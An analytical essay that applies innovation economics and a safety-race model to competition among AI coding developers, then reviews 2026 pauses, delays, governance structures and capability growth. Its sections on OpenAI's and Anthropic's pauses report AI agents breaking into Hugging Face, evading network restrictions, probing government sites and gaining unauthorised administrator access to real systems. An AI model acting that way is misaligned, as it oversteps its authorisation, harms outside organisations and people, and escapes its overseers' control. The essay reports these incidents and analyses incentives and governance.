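In *Economic Welfare and the Allocation of Resources for Invention*, Arrow (1962) compared a monopolist's incentive to invent with that of an inventor in a competitive industry. In his model, an invention lowers the cost of making a product, and nobody can use it without paying the inventor. Competition has already driven profits from the old method to zero, so all of the profit an inventor in a competitive industry earns from the new method is a gain. A monopolist gains only the increase in its profit, because part of the new profit replaces profit it already had. Economists call this the replacement effect.

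Suppose a company that sells a coding agent earns 10 a year and would earn 14 with a better model. If no rival can improve, the company would gain 4 a year from the better model. A newcomer that could earn the same 14 would gain all of it, because it has no existing revenue to replace. If the research cost the equivalent of 8 a year, only the newcomer would do it.

An improvement is worth more to the seller if a rival will make it when the seller doesn't. Suppose the seller's profit would then fall to 2. Improving first is now worth 14 − 2 = 12, three times as much as before, even though the profit from the better model is still 14. Economists call such an investment pre-emption.

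Gilbert (2006), in *Looking for Mr. Schumpeter*, explains the model of pre-emption that he and David Newbery published in 1982. In the model, the company that spends the most on research is certain to get the patent, as in an auction. For example, if a rival would earn 7 with the patent, it will spend at most 7 to get it. If the existing seller would earn 14 with the patent but only 2 if the rival got it, the seller will spend up to 12, and so it keeps its monopoly. This happens whenever two competing companies would together earn less than one monopolist, here 9 instead of 14.

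Most real cases lie between the two extremes. If q is the probability that a rival makes the improvement when the seller doesn't, improving first is worth 4 + 8q, which is 8 when q is 0.5.

Pre-emption depends on assumptions that don't fit coding products well. As Gilbert notes, the patent must block every other way into the market, and a rival that wins the patent must be unable to sell exclusive rights to the incumbent. No patent stops OpenAI from training a better coding model after Anthropic has trained one. Large developers can also pay for technology they failed to invent, as Google did when it licensed Windsurf's.

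Spending more doesn't guarantee success either. Reinganum (1984), in *Uncertain Innovation and the Persistence of Monopoly*, modeled the outcome as uncertain and found the opposite, that the incumbent invests less than its challenger. Her result applies most clearly when the invention makes the old product obsolete. She later extended the model to a series of inventions, each replacing the last, and again found that the current leader invests less than each challenger. That version resembles the coding market more closely, except that in the model every company but the latest winner gets nothing.

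Losing the lead has cost Anthropic much less than that. Its revenue kept growing in the third quarter of 2026, while OpenAI's models were improving. If a rival's improvement would reduce the seller's profit in the example from 10 to 8, rather than to 2, improving first is worth 6, not 12. A short lead also reduces the reward for improving first. If rivals catch up after four months, an advantage worth 12 a year brings in 4, and the seller has to improve three times a year to keep earning at the higher rate.

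Owning part of a rival, as Google owns part of Anthropic, slightly weakens a company's incentive to invest. If the seller owned a tenth of a rival that would earn 7 by improving first, it would receive 0.7, and its incentive to invest would fall from 12 to 11.3.

No seller of coding agents is a secure monopolist in Arrow's sense. Arrow considered a temporary lead that newcomers can challenge closer to competition than to monopoly. Even a secure monopolist might have more reason to improve its product than Arrow's analysis implies, because it can keep selling the old AI model to customers who won't pay for the new one. *Product Innovation Incentives* finds that, in one economic model with two differentiated products, a monopolist has more reason than a newcomer to introduce the new product if it is of higher quality, as a new flagship AI model normally is.

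Under the replacement effect, a leader would hold back a finished model while its rivals were far behind. A leader trying to pre-empt a rival would raise its research spending when that rival came close, by more than its revenue growth could explain. Developers don't usually publish the date on which they finish a model or how much they expect to lose to rivals, so outsiders can't test either prediction well.

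### Patent races

In a patent race, several companies pursue the same discovery and the first to make it takes the whole reward. In *Market Structure and Innovation*, Loury (1979) assumed that each company pays for its research at the start. Spending more makes an early discovery more likely, but luck also affects who wins. When at least two companies are racing, each additional rival leads every company to invest less, because each is less likely to win. The discovery still comes sooner on average, since more companies are looking for it.

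Lee and Wilde (1980), in a paper also titled *Market Structure and Innovation*, instead assumed that each company spends continuously until one wins. In their model, each company spends more when it has more rivals. A rival is then likely to win sooner, so a company can spend heavily without expecting to do so for long, and it may lose the prize if it doesn't.

The table shows both versions for an invented race. The prize is worth $200 million, the companies discount future income by 10% a year, and a company must spend four times as much to halve its expected time to discovery. A company working alone would take a year on average to make the discovery if it spent $100 million, or $100 million a year in Lee and Wilde's version.

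| Companies in the race | Loury: each company spends at the start | Loury: average time to discovery | Lee and Wilde: each company spends per year | Lee and Wilde: average time to discovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $25 million | 12.0 months | $48 million | 8.6 months |
| 3 | $21 million | 8.6 months | $66 million | 4.9 months |
| 4 | $18 million | 7.1 months | $74 million | 3.5 months |

Going from two companies to four cuts each company's spending by about a quarter in Loury's version and raises it by about half in Lee and Wilde's. In both, each company spends more than would be best for the companies as a group, because it ignores that its effort lowers everyone else's chance of winning. Sah and Stiglitz, in *The Invariance of R+D to the Number of Firms in the Industry*, describe a market in which companies choose how many projects to run, and the total amount of research doesn't depend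 on the number of companies.

AI developers pay in both ways. A long compute contract resembles Loury's upfront payment, while salaries and short-term rentals resemble Lee and Wilde's continuous spending. Anthropic's purchase commitments grew nearly fivefold in the first half of 2026, while OpenAI and Google were putting more into coding. This is consistent with Lee and Wilde's prediction that each firm spends more when it faces more rivals, but it isn't a clear test, because Anthropic's run-rate revenue had grown about as much by the end of May and both models predict that a larger prize raises spending. A fair test would compare a developer's spending before and after a strong rival entered the market, while its expected revenue stayed about the same.

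The race in AI coding also has no set end. A company that falls behind keeps selling its existing model and paying for its machines, and it can try again a few months later. Patent-race models therefore fit the race to be first with one new capability better than the whole business.

These models also assume that one company's spending doesn't raise another's costs, but AI developers rent machines and buy chips from many of the same suppliers. If suppliers can't deliver more machines this year and two developers each offer 50% more for the same capacity, both may get the machines they would have had anyway, at a higher price. Their rivalry then speeds up research only later, if the suppliers use the extra money to build more machines.

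### Close rivals and distant ones

Competition can encourage one company to innovate and discourage another in the same market. *Competition and Innovation* (Aghion, Bloom and colleagues, 2005) attributes this to how far followers are behind the leader. The table gives invented annual profits for two companies.

| | Weak competition | Fierce competition |
|---|---|---|
| Each company's profit when they are level | 5 | 1 |
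| Leader's profit | 10 | 9 |
| Follower's profit | 1 | 0 |
| Gain from pulling ahead when level | 5 | 8 |
| Follower's gain from drawing level | 4 | 1 |

When competition is fierce, companies with equally good products earn little, so they try harder to get ahead. A company that is behind has less reason to innovate, because it would earn little after catching up. Fiercer competition also means that more industries have a clear leader and a follower at any one time. As competition increases, innovation across the economy therefore rises at first and then falls, following an inverted U.

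Aghion and colleagues found this shape in data on 311 London-listed companies in 17 industries from 1973 to 1994. They measured innovation by US patents, weighted by how often later patents cited them, and competition by how thin an industry's profit margins were. They estimated that innovation peaked at a margin of about 5% of sales. Because innovation can also change how much competition an industry has, they used privatisations, the European single market and competition authorities' interventions to isolate the effect of competition, and found the same shape.

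AI developers don't fit on this curve. On the curve, a margin of zero represents perfect competition, but OpenAI's operating loss in the third quarter of 2026 was larger than its revenue. A loss like this reflects research spending and investors' willingness to fund losses, as well as pressure on prices.

The reasoning about distance is easier to apply. It predicts that Anthropic and OpenAI will both work hard on coding while their models are close, and that developers further behind will do less. But Google, which was behind, put more people and money into coding in 2026. It may have hoped to take the lead without first catching up, which the economic model assumes is impossible.

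In *Preemption, Leapfrogging and Competition in Patent Races*, Fudenberg, Gilbert and colleagues examine how a race changes when followers can jump ahead. They start with a race in which research experience raises a company's chance of discovery and both companies would lose money if neither ever gave up. If the follower can never overtake the leader in experience, even a tiny head start decides the race. The follower drops out immediately because it knows the leader will be first to reach the point where staying is worthwhile.

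If the research has several stages, however, the follower may get lucky and finish an early stage first. In that case, companies that are nearly even compete hard, and one that falls too far behind gives up. A follower can also catch up when the leader learns of the follower's progress only after a delay.

In coding, each new generation of models gives followers another chance. OpenAI, Google and SpaceX all put more into coding in 2026 while they were behind, as one would expect if they thought they could still lead. But several sellers can make money in a growing market, so these developers may also have stayed because second place was worth having. The theory would have stronger support if a well-funded follower stopped training its own coding models once a rival's lead looked permanent.

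The research feedback loop could produce such a lead if better agents helped their maker more than copying helped its followers. The models don't settle whether a leader would then work harder. In simulations by Ulrich Doraszelski that Gilbert describes, a leader sometimes relies on its existing knowledge and spends less, while the follower spends more to catch up. This always happens when additional experience brings diminishing benefits. When the benefits grow with experience, a company has more reason to keep adding to its knowledge, but a follower that has already learned enough may still try to catch up.

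The working-paper version of the study by Aghion and colleagues predicts that companies under more pressure from debt may innovate more, especially where competition is weak. The notes that Anthropic may issue to Broadcom have revenue conditions and would put Anthropic under this kind of pressure. But competition in coding is strong, so the model would predict a smaller effect.

### Speed against safety

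A company can also get ahead by taking fewer precautions. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models several teams that compete to build the first very powerful AI. Each team has a capability c and chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety). The team with the highest c − s wins. Its AI works as intended with probability s and causes a disaster otherwise.

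A team with a capability of 0.9 and a safety level of 0.6 scores 0.3. It loses to a team with a capability of 0.7 and a safety level of 0.2, which scores 0.5. The less capable team wins because its safety level is lower, which also raises the chance of a disaster to 80%.

How much teams cut corners on safety depends partly on how much they mind losing, which Armstrong and colleagues call enmity, e. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, so a team with an enmity of 1 considers losing as bad as a disaster. Each team's capability is drawn at random between 0 and a maximum, μ. When μ is large, differences in capability affect who wins more than cutting corners does.

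If all n teams know nothing about anyone's capability, including their own, each chooses

s = μ ÷ (e × n), up to a maximum of 1.

If the teams know everyone's capability, the leader wins, and its safety level is its lead over the second team divided by the enmity between teams. With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4. To match the leader's score, the second team would have to lower its own safety level to 0.2, which would make winning worth 0.2 to it. Letting the leader win is worth 0.4 × 0.5, which is also 0.2, so the second team gains nothing by lowering its safety level, but it would gain if the leader chose a level above 0.4.

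The next table applies their formulas with μ set to 1. The percentages are chances of disaster within the model, not forecasts for real AI.

| What each team knows | 2 teams, e = 1 | 5 teams, e = 1 | 2 teams, e = 0.5 | 5 teams, e = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No team's capability | 50% | 80% | 0% | 60% |
| Only its own capability | 67% | 83% | 56% | 72% |
| Every team's capability | 67% | 83% | 42% | 67% |

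Additional teams usually make a disaster more likely, and so does greater enmity. The risk is also higher when teams know something about capabilities than when they know nothing. A team that knows it is weak takes bigger risks to catch up, and a leader that knows its rival is close takes fewer precautions to stay ahead. More teams can sometimes lower the risk, however. If each team knows only its own capability, and μ is 6 and e is 0.5, the risk falls from about 2.1% with two teams to 0.5% with five, because only weak teams take risks in that case and a weak team is less likely to beat four rivals than one.

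Developers of AI coding products know a good deal about each other because they publish benchmark scores and sell their models to anyone. The economic model therefore predicts that the leader will take more precautions the larger its lead is. To test this, outsiders would need to compare the size of the lead with the time developers spend on testing and the compute they use for safety work, over several generations of AI models. Anthropic's disclosure about compute for safety work covers only one week.

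The model has a single prize and no income before it, whereas coding products earn money throughout the race. Adding income can raise or lower the leader's safety level, depending on whether the loser keeps its income. Suppose each team already has income worth as much as the prize, and a disaster would destroy that income. If the loser keeps its income, the leader in the example can raise its safety level from 0.4 to 0.8, because its rival has more to lose from a disaster. If the loser also loses its income, the leader has to lower its safety level to about 0.27, because the rival has a stronger reason to win.

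The effect of coding revenue on caution therefore depends on how much of that revenue a developer keeps when it falls behind. In this version of the model, customers make the race more dangerous if they switch quickly and safer if they stay. Anthropic's continued growth in the third quarter suggests that a developer that falls behind can keep most of its income for a while, but it is not yet known how much a leading developer would keep after several generations of weaker models.

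### When does the market reward safety?

In *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*, Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019) argue that competition can lead companies to invest less in safety than they otherwise would. They believe that many companies would prefer less risk but can't safely choose it alone. Economists call this a collective action problem.

Suppose two developers would each earn 10 from a release if both tested their models carefully, and 8 if both rushed. If only one rushed, it would earn 12 and the other 5. Whatever the other does, each developer earns more by rushing, so both rush and earn 8, although each would have earned 10 if both had tested carefully.

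Cooperation can be easier when developers compete over repeated releases than when they race for a single prize. Suppose each developer promises to be careful for as long as the other is. A developer that rushes gains 2 once, then loses 2 on every later release because its rival rushes too. If there is always at least a 50% chance of another release, keeping the promise is at least as good for a developer as breaking it.

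Cooperation is harder to sustain if developers expect one release to give somebody a permanent lead, because another round of competition is then less likely. Developers also need to find out whether their rivals kept their promises. Outsiders could look for agreements that let rivals or an independent inspector check a developer's testing, and then see whether developers kept to them when a rival was close.

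Buyers can also reward safety directly when unsafe products harm them. If a coding agent deletes a company's database or leaks its code, the company knows which product was responsible and can stop paying for it. Developers therefore have a commercial reason to prevent such failures. This incentive is weaker when faults take months to appear, because by then the developer has already been paid and may have replaced the model.

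Customers have much less reason to punish a developer when its product harms other people. If a criminal uses an agent to break into a hospital's computers, the hospital may have no subscription to cancel. The criminal may even prefer the product with the fewest restrictions.

Suppose that releasing a model a month early would earn its developer an extra $100 million and add one percentage point to the risk of a $50 billion accident. If the developer would have to pay $5 billion of the damage, its expected cost is $50 million, so it profits from the early release, even though the total expected cost is $500 million. The developer would expect to lose money by releasing early only if it had to bear more than $10 billion, or a fifth of the damage, through lawsuits, fines or lost sales.

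The model by Armstrong and colleagues also omits harm to outsiders, since it counts a disaster only as a loss to the teams themselves. A developer that cares less about harm to others than about its own losses could take more risk than the model predicts. Evidence that the market corrects this would be customers leaving a developer, or paying it less, after its product harmed people who had never bought it, even though the product still worked well for the customers.

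## Has commercial success made it harder to slow down?

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, has argued both that commercial success makes it harder to slow down and that it doesn't. In January 2026 he called the trillions of dollars at stake in AI a "trap", Quartz reports. On 19 November, when Anthropic's shares began trading, he said that the listing put the company "in a stronger financial position" and strengthened its resolve to do the right thing. He also promised to take as long as necessary over safety and said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure", according to Hindustan Times.

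OpenAI and Anthropic paused, delayed or withheld models several times in 2026, which allows a rough test of how revenue affects developers' willingness to slow down. If revenue makes delay too costly, developers should hold back less as they earn more, and stop mainly when something forces them to. If profit instead makes it easier to wait, the developers with the strongest finances should wait longest, even when nothing has gone wrong.

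### Anthropic's dropped pledge

In September 2023 Anthropic published the first version of its Responsible Scaling Policy, which promised to pause development if its models advanced faster than its ability to keep them safe. It dropped that promise in version 3.0, in February 2026. According to *Anthropic Kept Every Promise It Could Afford*, a post critical of the company on the programmer's blog Tech Trenches, Anthropic now publishes safety goals, called Frontier Safety Roadmaps, and grades its own progress.

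Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, told Time that promises by one company no longer made sense "if competitors are blazing ahead". He argued that the world is no safer if one developer pauses while the others keep moving fast. Semafor reported at the time that Anthropic would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor.

Tech Trenches compares the pledge with Anthropic's valuation, which was about $4 billion when the company made the pledge, $183 billion in September 2025 and $380 billion in the month the company dropped it. The blog doesn't claim that the rising valuation led Anthropic to drop the pledge, and the dates are weak evidence that it did, since Anthropic kept the pledge while its valuation rose 45-fold and dropped it while the valuation doubled. Kaplan's reason for dropping it would also apply to a developer with no revenue.

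Revenue growth made a promised pause in development more expensive for Anthropic. The company took in about $10 million a quarter in 2023, and by February 2026 it was taking in revenue at a rate of $3.5 billion a quarter. A pause wouldn't have stopped sales of existing models, but even a 10% loss of sales would have cost $350 million a quarter, more than eight times the company's revenue for all of 2023.

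### Sources of pressure

Anthropic warned investors in its S-1 that its precautions might make its models improve more slowly than those of less cautious rivals, TechCentral.ie reports. thezvi concludes from the filing that Anthropic will admit outside evaluators but won't otherwise slow down on its own, because it thinks other measures have to apply to the whole industry. But Anthropic also disclosed in the filing that it had delayed a training run by more than a month without waiting for anyone else. The company therefore seems willing to delay briefly on its own, but to slow down for longer only if its rivals do too.

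Competition affected Anthropic's decisions in September. Amodei called for an industry-wide slowdown on 12 September, nine days after OpenAI began releasing GPT-6 Astra. Three people told Reuters that Anthropic was considering releasing a new model before its share sale to counter Astra (*Anthropic considers releasing new AI model ahead of IPO, sources say*, The Standard). Some investors were reconsidering whether Anthropic still led in business tools. Anthropic released Claude Opus 5.5 on 22 September.

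Opus 5.5 must have been nearly finished when Amodei wrote his essay. One of the three sources said Anthropic was evaluating the next model's safety as part of the decision. The report shows that a rival's success and the coming share sale influenced the discussion about when to release, but not that Anthropic cut its safety testing short.

Anthropic's compute contracts put less pressure on it to avoid short delays than their size suggests. Anthropic owes roughly $8 billion every six weeks over the first year, whether or not a training run starts on time, but it can use the machines for other research or to serve customers, so a delay might even raise revenue for a few weeks. Over several years, the contracts put more pressure on Anthropic to develop new models, because it needs much higher revenue to pay for them and its newest models bring in most of its sales.

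Staff and founders who own listed shares can see each day what a decision costs them. Most existing shareholders must wait up to 180 days, or until May 2027, before they can sell all their shares, and the founders must wait up to a year, according to The Tech Portal. Amodei owns about 245 million shares, based on figures in Financial Express. They were worth about $26 billion at the end of November, so a 10% fall in the share price would cost him about $2.6 billion on paper.

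Anthropic's shares rose 15.9% to $106.45 on 30 November, the day Amodei publicised the training delay, according to WPXI's *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns*, an Associated Press report. That added about $190 billion to the company's value. But investors already knew about most of the delay from the S-1, published five weeks earlier. Index funds also had to buy the stock that day because the index provider MSCI was adding it to its global indexes, as Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out. And over the preceding weekend there had been rumours, which Anthropic has not confirmed, that it had made a breakthrough in using AI to defeat encryption. The rise is therefore poor evidence that investors welcome caution, though it suggests that a six-week delay didn't alarm them.

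### The pauses and delays of 2026

The table lists the main cases in which a developer delayed or withheld a model. The last column estimates how much revenue the developer lost by doing so, assuming the model would have raised its sales by 10%. The 10% is invented, and doubling it would double each estimate.

| Step | What prompted it | Length | Estimated lost revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic withholds Mythos from general sale | The model's abilities | February to June | $1.0 billion |
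| OpenAI pauses part of its training | Its agents' attack on another company | Two weeks in August | $0.15 billion |
| Anthropic suspends some security tests and training | Break-ins by its own models | Several weeks in summer | Unknown |
| OpenAI restricts Astra's hacking abilities | OpenAI's own danger threshold | Since September | Unknown |
| OpenAI pauses tool use by its most capable models | Agents evading restrictions | From late September, end date unpublished | Unknown |
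| OpenAI shelves GPT-6.1 Astra | Internal safety tests | 17 to 47 days until the next version | $0.2 billion to $0.5 billion |
| Anthropic delays training its next model | Security and alignment, with no incident according to Amodei | At least six weeks, to January 2027 | $0.9 billion |

### OpenAI's pauses

In July, during a test of their hacking skills, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. They used stolen credentials and a previously unknown flaw, according to KTVU's *Anthropic CEO announces delay in training company's latest AI model*. In August, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on models it was preparing for release. It also delayed its largest planned training run until 28 August, as it explained in *Path to Astra* (2026).

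OpenAI began releasing Astra six days after that run resumed, so the pause can't have delayed Astra by much. The pause also left few machines idle, because OpenAI's teams moved most of the affected computing to other models.

OpenAI announced a broader pause in late September, covering training, evaluation and other use of its most capable models with tools. Press Trust of India traced the pause to an agent that had evaded network restrictions during training on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press instead linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. In both accounts, OpenAI was responding to misbehaviour that had already occurred.

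OpenAI then shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which it had planned to release in October. In internal tests, the model did not reliably keep to what it was authorised to do, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters. OpenAI gave up some sales, but it kept offering the earlier Astra and a smaller GPT-6.1 model called Terra. It released GPT-6.2 on 17 November, two and a half to seven weeks after the shelved model was due.

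Restricting one use of a model probably costs a developer less revenue than withholding the whole model. OpenAI limited Astra's full hacking abilities to a small group of testers and sold the rest of the model widely. Within weeks, Astra accounted for about 13% of the business AI spending tracked by Ramp, compared with 8% for Anthropic's Fable. Security companies might have paid a lot for the restricted functions, but OpenAI hasn't published an estimate of that lost revenue.

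Customers do not seem to have forced OpenAI to stop. In mid-September, two months after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, users of OpenRouter, a service that gives programmers access to many models, spent more on OpenAI's models than on Anthropic's for the first time in over two and a half years. If customers left because of the attack, new buyers attracted by Astra more than replaced them on that service.

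### Anthropic's delays

Anthropic withheld Mythos before its own models' break-ins became known. In April it called the model too dangerous for the public. According to Tech Trenches, Amodei wrote in October that Anthropic had probably lost "a significant chunk of a several-month model lead" by holding Mythos back from February to June.

The table's estimate of $1 billion is based on the roughly $10 billion Anthropic took in over those four months. The true figure may be lower because Anthropic had little spare compute to run Mythos, so it missed out more on charging a higher price than on making additional sales. Its revenue more than doubled in the second quarter even though its strongest model was not on general sale.

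Anthropic suspended some security tests and higher-risk training after four of its models entered real computer systems without permission. An outside company's test environment had allowed internet access by mistake during exercises lasting 10 to 34 hours. One model gained administrator access, collected credentials and read a person's private information, The Indian Express reports. Anthropic released Opus 5.5 within weeks of announcing the suspension, so any delay to that model was probably short.

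Anthropic's training delay is the best evidence that a developer with strong finances can choose to wait. The company moved the start of pretraining, the first and largest stage of building a model, from November to January. Amodei wanted better protection against theft of the model's weights (the numbers that make it work) and better alignment (the model behaving as its developers intend). He says there had been no security incident or credible concern about one.

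Anthropic had practical reasons for concern even without a new incident. Mathur reports in *Anthropic pushes next AI model to January* that an unauthorised group had gained access to Mythos on the day it was announced, and that the company had found and fixed more than 18,000 security problems in its own systems. Anthropic also built restricted computing clusters for its most sensitive models.

Anthropic also moved staff to safety and security work. Dozens of technical employees had already left the teams that build and run models, and more than 100 others were following in November, according to *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* (Nolan, 2026). That second group is about 2% of Anthropic's 5,300 employees, but it includes senior technical leaders. Anthropic continued its smaller experiments, which Amodei expects to make up "some (but far from all)" of the lost time,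 according to *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026).

Anthropic could easily afford the delay. The estimated $0.9 billion is about 1% of its annual run-rate and less than half a percent of the cash it had after the share sale. The possible loss of its competitive position matters more. Amodei writes that leading US developers are rarely more than a few months apart. If Anthropic had a three-month lead, a six-week delay would use up half of it. If a tenth of its customers' spending then moved to a rival for a year, Anthropic would lose about $8 billion.

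Amodei also disclosed that Anthropic had stopped the general release of new frontier models until it improved the software that detects misuse, and had limited its own staff's use of one model. He calls the setbacks "costly delays", according to Scripps News' *Anthropic is pausing the release of advanced AI models to improve safety*. But Anthropic released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November, ten days before its shares began trading. It hasn't published enough about the withheld models for outsiders to estimate what they would have earned.

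### Was the training delay real?

Tech Trenches objects that nobody outside Anthropic saw the original November date or will see the training start. The company alone decides when its security is good enough. The blog also points out that Anthropic presented the delay as a business risk before the share sale and as safety leadership afterwards.

Commenters on the LessWrong post *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) disagreed about the announced pause. One asked whether Anthropic had simply finished pretraining a group of models and would have spent the six weeks on later stages of their training anyway. Another replied that moving so many researchers to safety work was costly. A third expected an employee to expose the claim if it were false.

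Anthropic probably postponed something, because it first disclosed the delay in a prospectus, where a false statement could expose it to lawsuits. But outsiders can't tell how long the delay would have been without the safety work. The evaluators Anthropic has admitted could settle this by checking the original schedule and publishing the date training begins.

### What explains the pauses?

Incidents or worrying test results explain the pauses better than profits do. OpenAI paused training twice and shelved a model even though its operating loss in the third quarter was larger than its revenue. No order from a regulator appears in the accounts of these decisions, although the US Federal Trade Commission formally demanded information from Anthropic about its products' safety in October. The clearest case in 2026 of officials forcing a developer to act was the summer order that made Anthropic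 switch off its top models.

Anthropic withheld Mythos and delayed the training run, the only two steps that didn't follow a reported accident. It was close to covering its costs for much of that time, which fits the idea that sound finances make it easier for a developer to wait. But the two developers also differ in their leaders, policies and safety records, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of money.

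A company's lead over its rivals may affect its willingness to slow down more than its cash does. Anthropic withheld Mythos when it thought it was months ahead, and discussed a quick release when Astra was winning customers. This fits race models in which the leader takes more care when its lead is larger. The training delay fits them less well, because OpenAI was close behind or ahead by then, although OpenAI had also lost time to its own pauses.

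All of these steps were short or limited to particular uses, and both companies kept selling strong models throughout. The steps show that commercially successful developers can delay a model by weeks or months. Neither company has yet had to decide whether to go a year without new models for the sake of safety.

### Proposals to slow down together

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) argued that developers must improve their models' capabilities more slowly so that safety work can keep up. His reasons were that AI had begun to speed up the development of its successors, and that the attack on Hugging Face showed what a group of misaligned agents might do if they were more capable. He wrote that spending an extra year or two on alignment could greatly reduce the risk of serious harm.

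He proposed three steps. Developers would give independent evaluators the same access as employees, developers in democratic countries would agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of progress, and the governments of those countries would seek an agreement with authoritarian states. Anthropic committed only to the first step.

Amodei argues for coordination partly on commercial grounds. He wrote that it would give developers time "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A developer that slows down alone may lose customers to the others. But competition law can forbid rivals from agreeing on how fast to develop or sell their products. Hindustan Times' *Should Anthropic press pause on a potential $2trn IPO?* reports that he therefore wanted a legal waiver from the US government for voluntary cooperation.

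Sam Altman of OpenAI agreed and promised to admit evaluators too. Alberto notes in *The AI Industry Has Finally Discovered the Hardest Test* that Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind also expressed support. Elon Musk supported the call but doubted that research would slow. He suggested that developers could instead withhold new abilities from the public, according to Outlook India's *Anthropic CEO Calls For AI Industry To Slow Down, Proposes Three-Step Plan*. That would limit misuse by customers, but developers could still use the withheld models to build stronger ones.

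Governments were less receptive. President Trump rejected a slowdown, saying "whoever wins AI wins", and the Chinese state newspaper Global Times called the essay an attempt to hold back China's AI development. The US and China have since agreed on a hotline for reporting AI incidents. Amodei welcomed the agreement, but it does not limit how fast AI is developed.

Rivals also used the call for caution against each other. Altman told Fortune that safety problems made this "an ill-advised moment to go public", just as Anthropic was preparing to do so. OpenAI had already indicated it was unlikely to be ready until 2027, so he gave up little by waiting. Brad Gerstner, whose firm had helped lead Anthropic's latest funding round, replied that the market "knows how to price risk".

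*We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026) sets out principles for a US law. Developers would have to assess risks before training frontier models or using them internally, and regulators could block models that reached certain capabilities without adequate safeguards. The law would also require evaluators inside each company. Amodei still considers stopping AI development "infeasible and undesirable", partly because authoritarian states might then build it first.

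Amodei suggests that developers should wait 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. Anthropic will try a 14-day wait by itself, so it is asking for a legal minimum four to six times as long as its voluntary wait. The difference gives a rough idea of how much competition limits what Anthropic will do alone, though it describes the shorter wait as an experiment. Safety and security research are exempt. Amodei writes that an evaluator could judge which work counts, but Tech Trenches notes that he doesn't say anyone will check whether Anthropic keeps to the 14 days.

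Critics also say the proposed law could give Anthropic a commercial advantage. Tech Trenches argues that a company with $81 billion from a share sale can afford testing and delays far more easily than a smaller developer trying to catch up. The law could therefore protect Anthropic's position even as it slows the company down.

An earlier draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress was weaker. It would have let the Commerce Department ask a judge to halt a model only over an imminent risk of more than $1 billion in damage, or of more than 50 deaths or serious injuries. It would also have overridden some state safety rules. After the draft leaked in October, an Anthropic policy lead said the company would revise the part about state law. Amodei now argues that a federal law should be "a floor rather than a ceiling", according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls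 for AI guardrails in new essay*.

OpenAI published its own appeal on the same day. Altman and the company's president, Greg Brockman, wrote that they would rather never build superintelligence than lose control of it, and asked other developers to promise the same. They did not propose a measurable limit or a body to enforce one, so outsiders could not tell whether a developer had broken the promise.

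### Who can overrule whom?

Public shareholders can't force Anthropic to speed up. Its seven founders jointly hold a special share with 50.1% of the votes on general matters, and each founder has one vote in deciding how to use it. The Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial interest in the company, elects four of the seven directors. The founders' votes decide who fills the other three seats.

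NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?* explains that the Trust can't dismiss Amodei directly but can replace four directors, who could then outvote the rest and dismiss him. thezvi finds that the founders can overrule the Trust if Anthropic's employees vote with them. If the Trust wanted to stop a training run and the founders disagreed, the employees could therefore decide the dispute, and many of them own shares whose value depends on the outcome.

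The founders' special share will disappear once most of them have left. According to The Standard's *Who controls powerful AI?*, directors would then serve staggered three-year terms, which would still slow down a takeover. thezvi considers the Trust a good body for corporate governance but doubts that it is equipped to oversee AI safety.

Anthropic is also a public benefit corporation, so its directors must balance shareholders' financial interests against its stated mission and the interests of people affected by its conduct. This protects a board that accepts lower profits for the sake of safety, but does little to force a board to accept them. Delaware law gives directors wide discretion over the balance, and only shareholders with a large enough stake can sue to enforce it. People harmed by an AI system must rely on other laws. Moran reports that a coalition of advocacy groups has sued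 Anthropic and other developers, alleging that they knowingly built models capable of catastrophic harm.

OpenAI has a similar structure, but a charity, the OpenAI Foundation, controls the business, which became a public benefit corporation in October 2025. The Foundation appoints and can remove the directors of the business, and the Foundation's safety committee can halt the release of a model. Under agreements with the attorneys general of Delaware and California, directors must consider only OpenAI's mission when deciding safety and security questions, a stricter duty than Anthropic's general balancing test.

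The Foundation also owned about 26% of the business when OpenAI adopted this structure, a stake then worth about $130 billion. It therefore has more money for its charitable work when OpenAI grows, whereas Anthropic's Trust has no claim on the company's profits. But OpenAI's founders have no special share that would let them outvote the Foundation.

A board with formal control may be unable to enforce a decision that employees oppose. OpenAI's non-profit board dismissed Altman in November 2023, and more than 700 of the company's roughly 770 employees threatened to leave. Many of them had an upcoming chance to sell shares at a valuation of around $86 billion. Altman returned within five days, and most of the directors who had dismissed him left the board.

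## Has the money changed the pace of AI progress?

On the broadest measure, AI models began to improve faster before the revenue from coding products arrived, whereas the speedup should have come afterward if the revenue had caused it. That measure, the Epoch Capabilities Index, combines many benchmarks into one scale, on which Claude 3.5 Sonnet scores 130 and GPT-5 scores 150. Epoch AI's *Frontier AI capabilities accelerated* finds that the best score rose by about 8 points a year until April 2024 and by about 15 points a year after that. Claude Code came out ten months after the speedup began. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* notes that the speedup roughly coincided with the rise of reasoning models, which work through a problem in text before they answer, and with developers' growing use of reinforcement learning.

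### Capability and revenue since 2024

The table compares the best scores published by Epoch AI with the combined run-rate revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic. The revenue figures come from *An update on AI's most important number* (You and Bye, 2026).

| Period | Combined run-rate revenue | Revenue growth per year | Best score | Rise per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | $2.1bn to $6.5bn | 3.1 times | 126.2 to 142.7 | 16.5 points |
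| 2025 | $6.5bn to $30bn | 4.7 times | 142.7 to 155.1 | 12.4 points |
| January to early August 2026 | $30bn to $105bn | 7.5 times | 155.1 to 162.5 | about 13 points |

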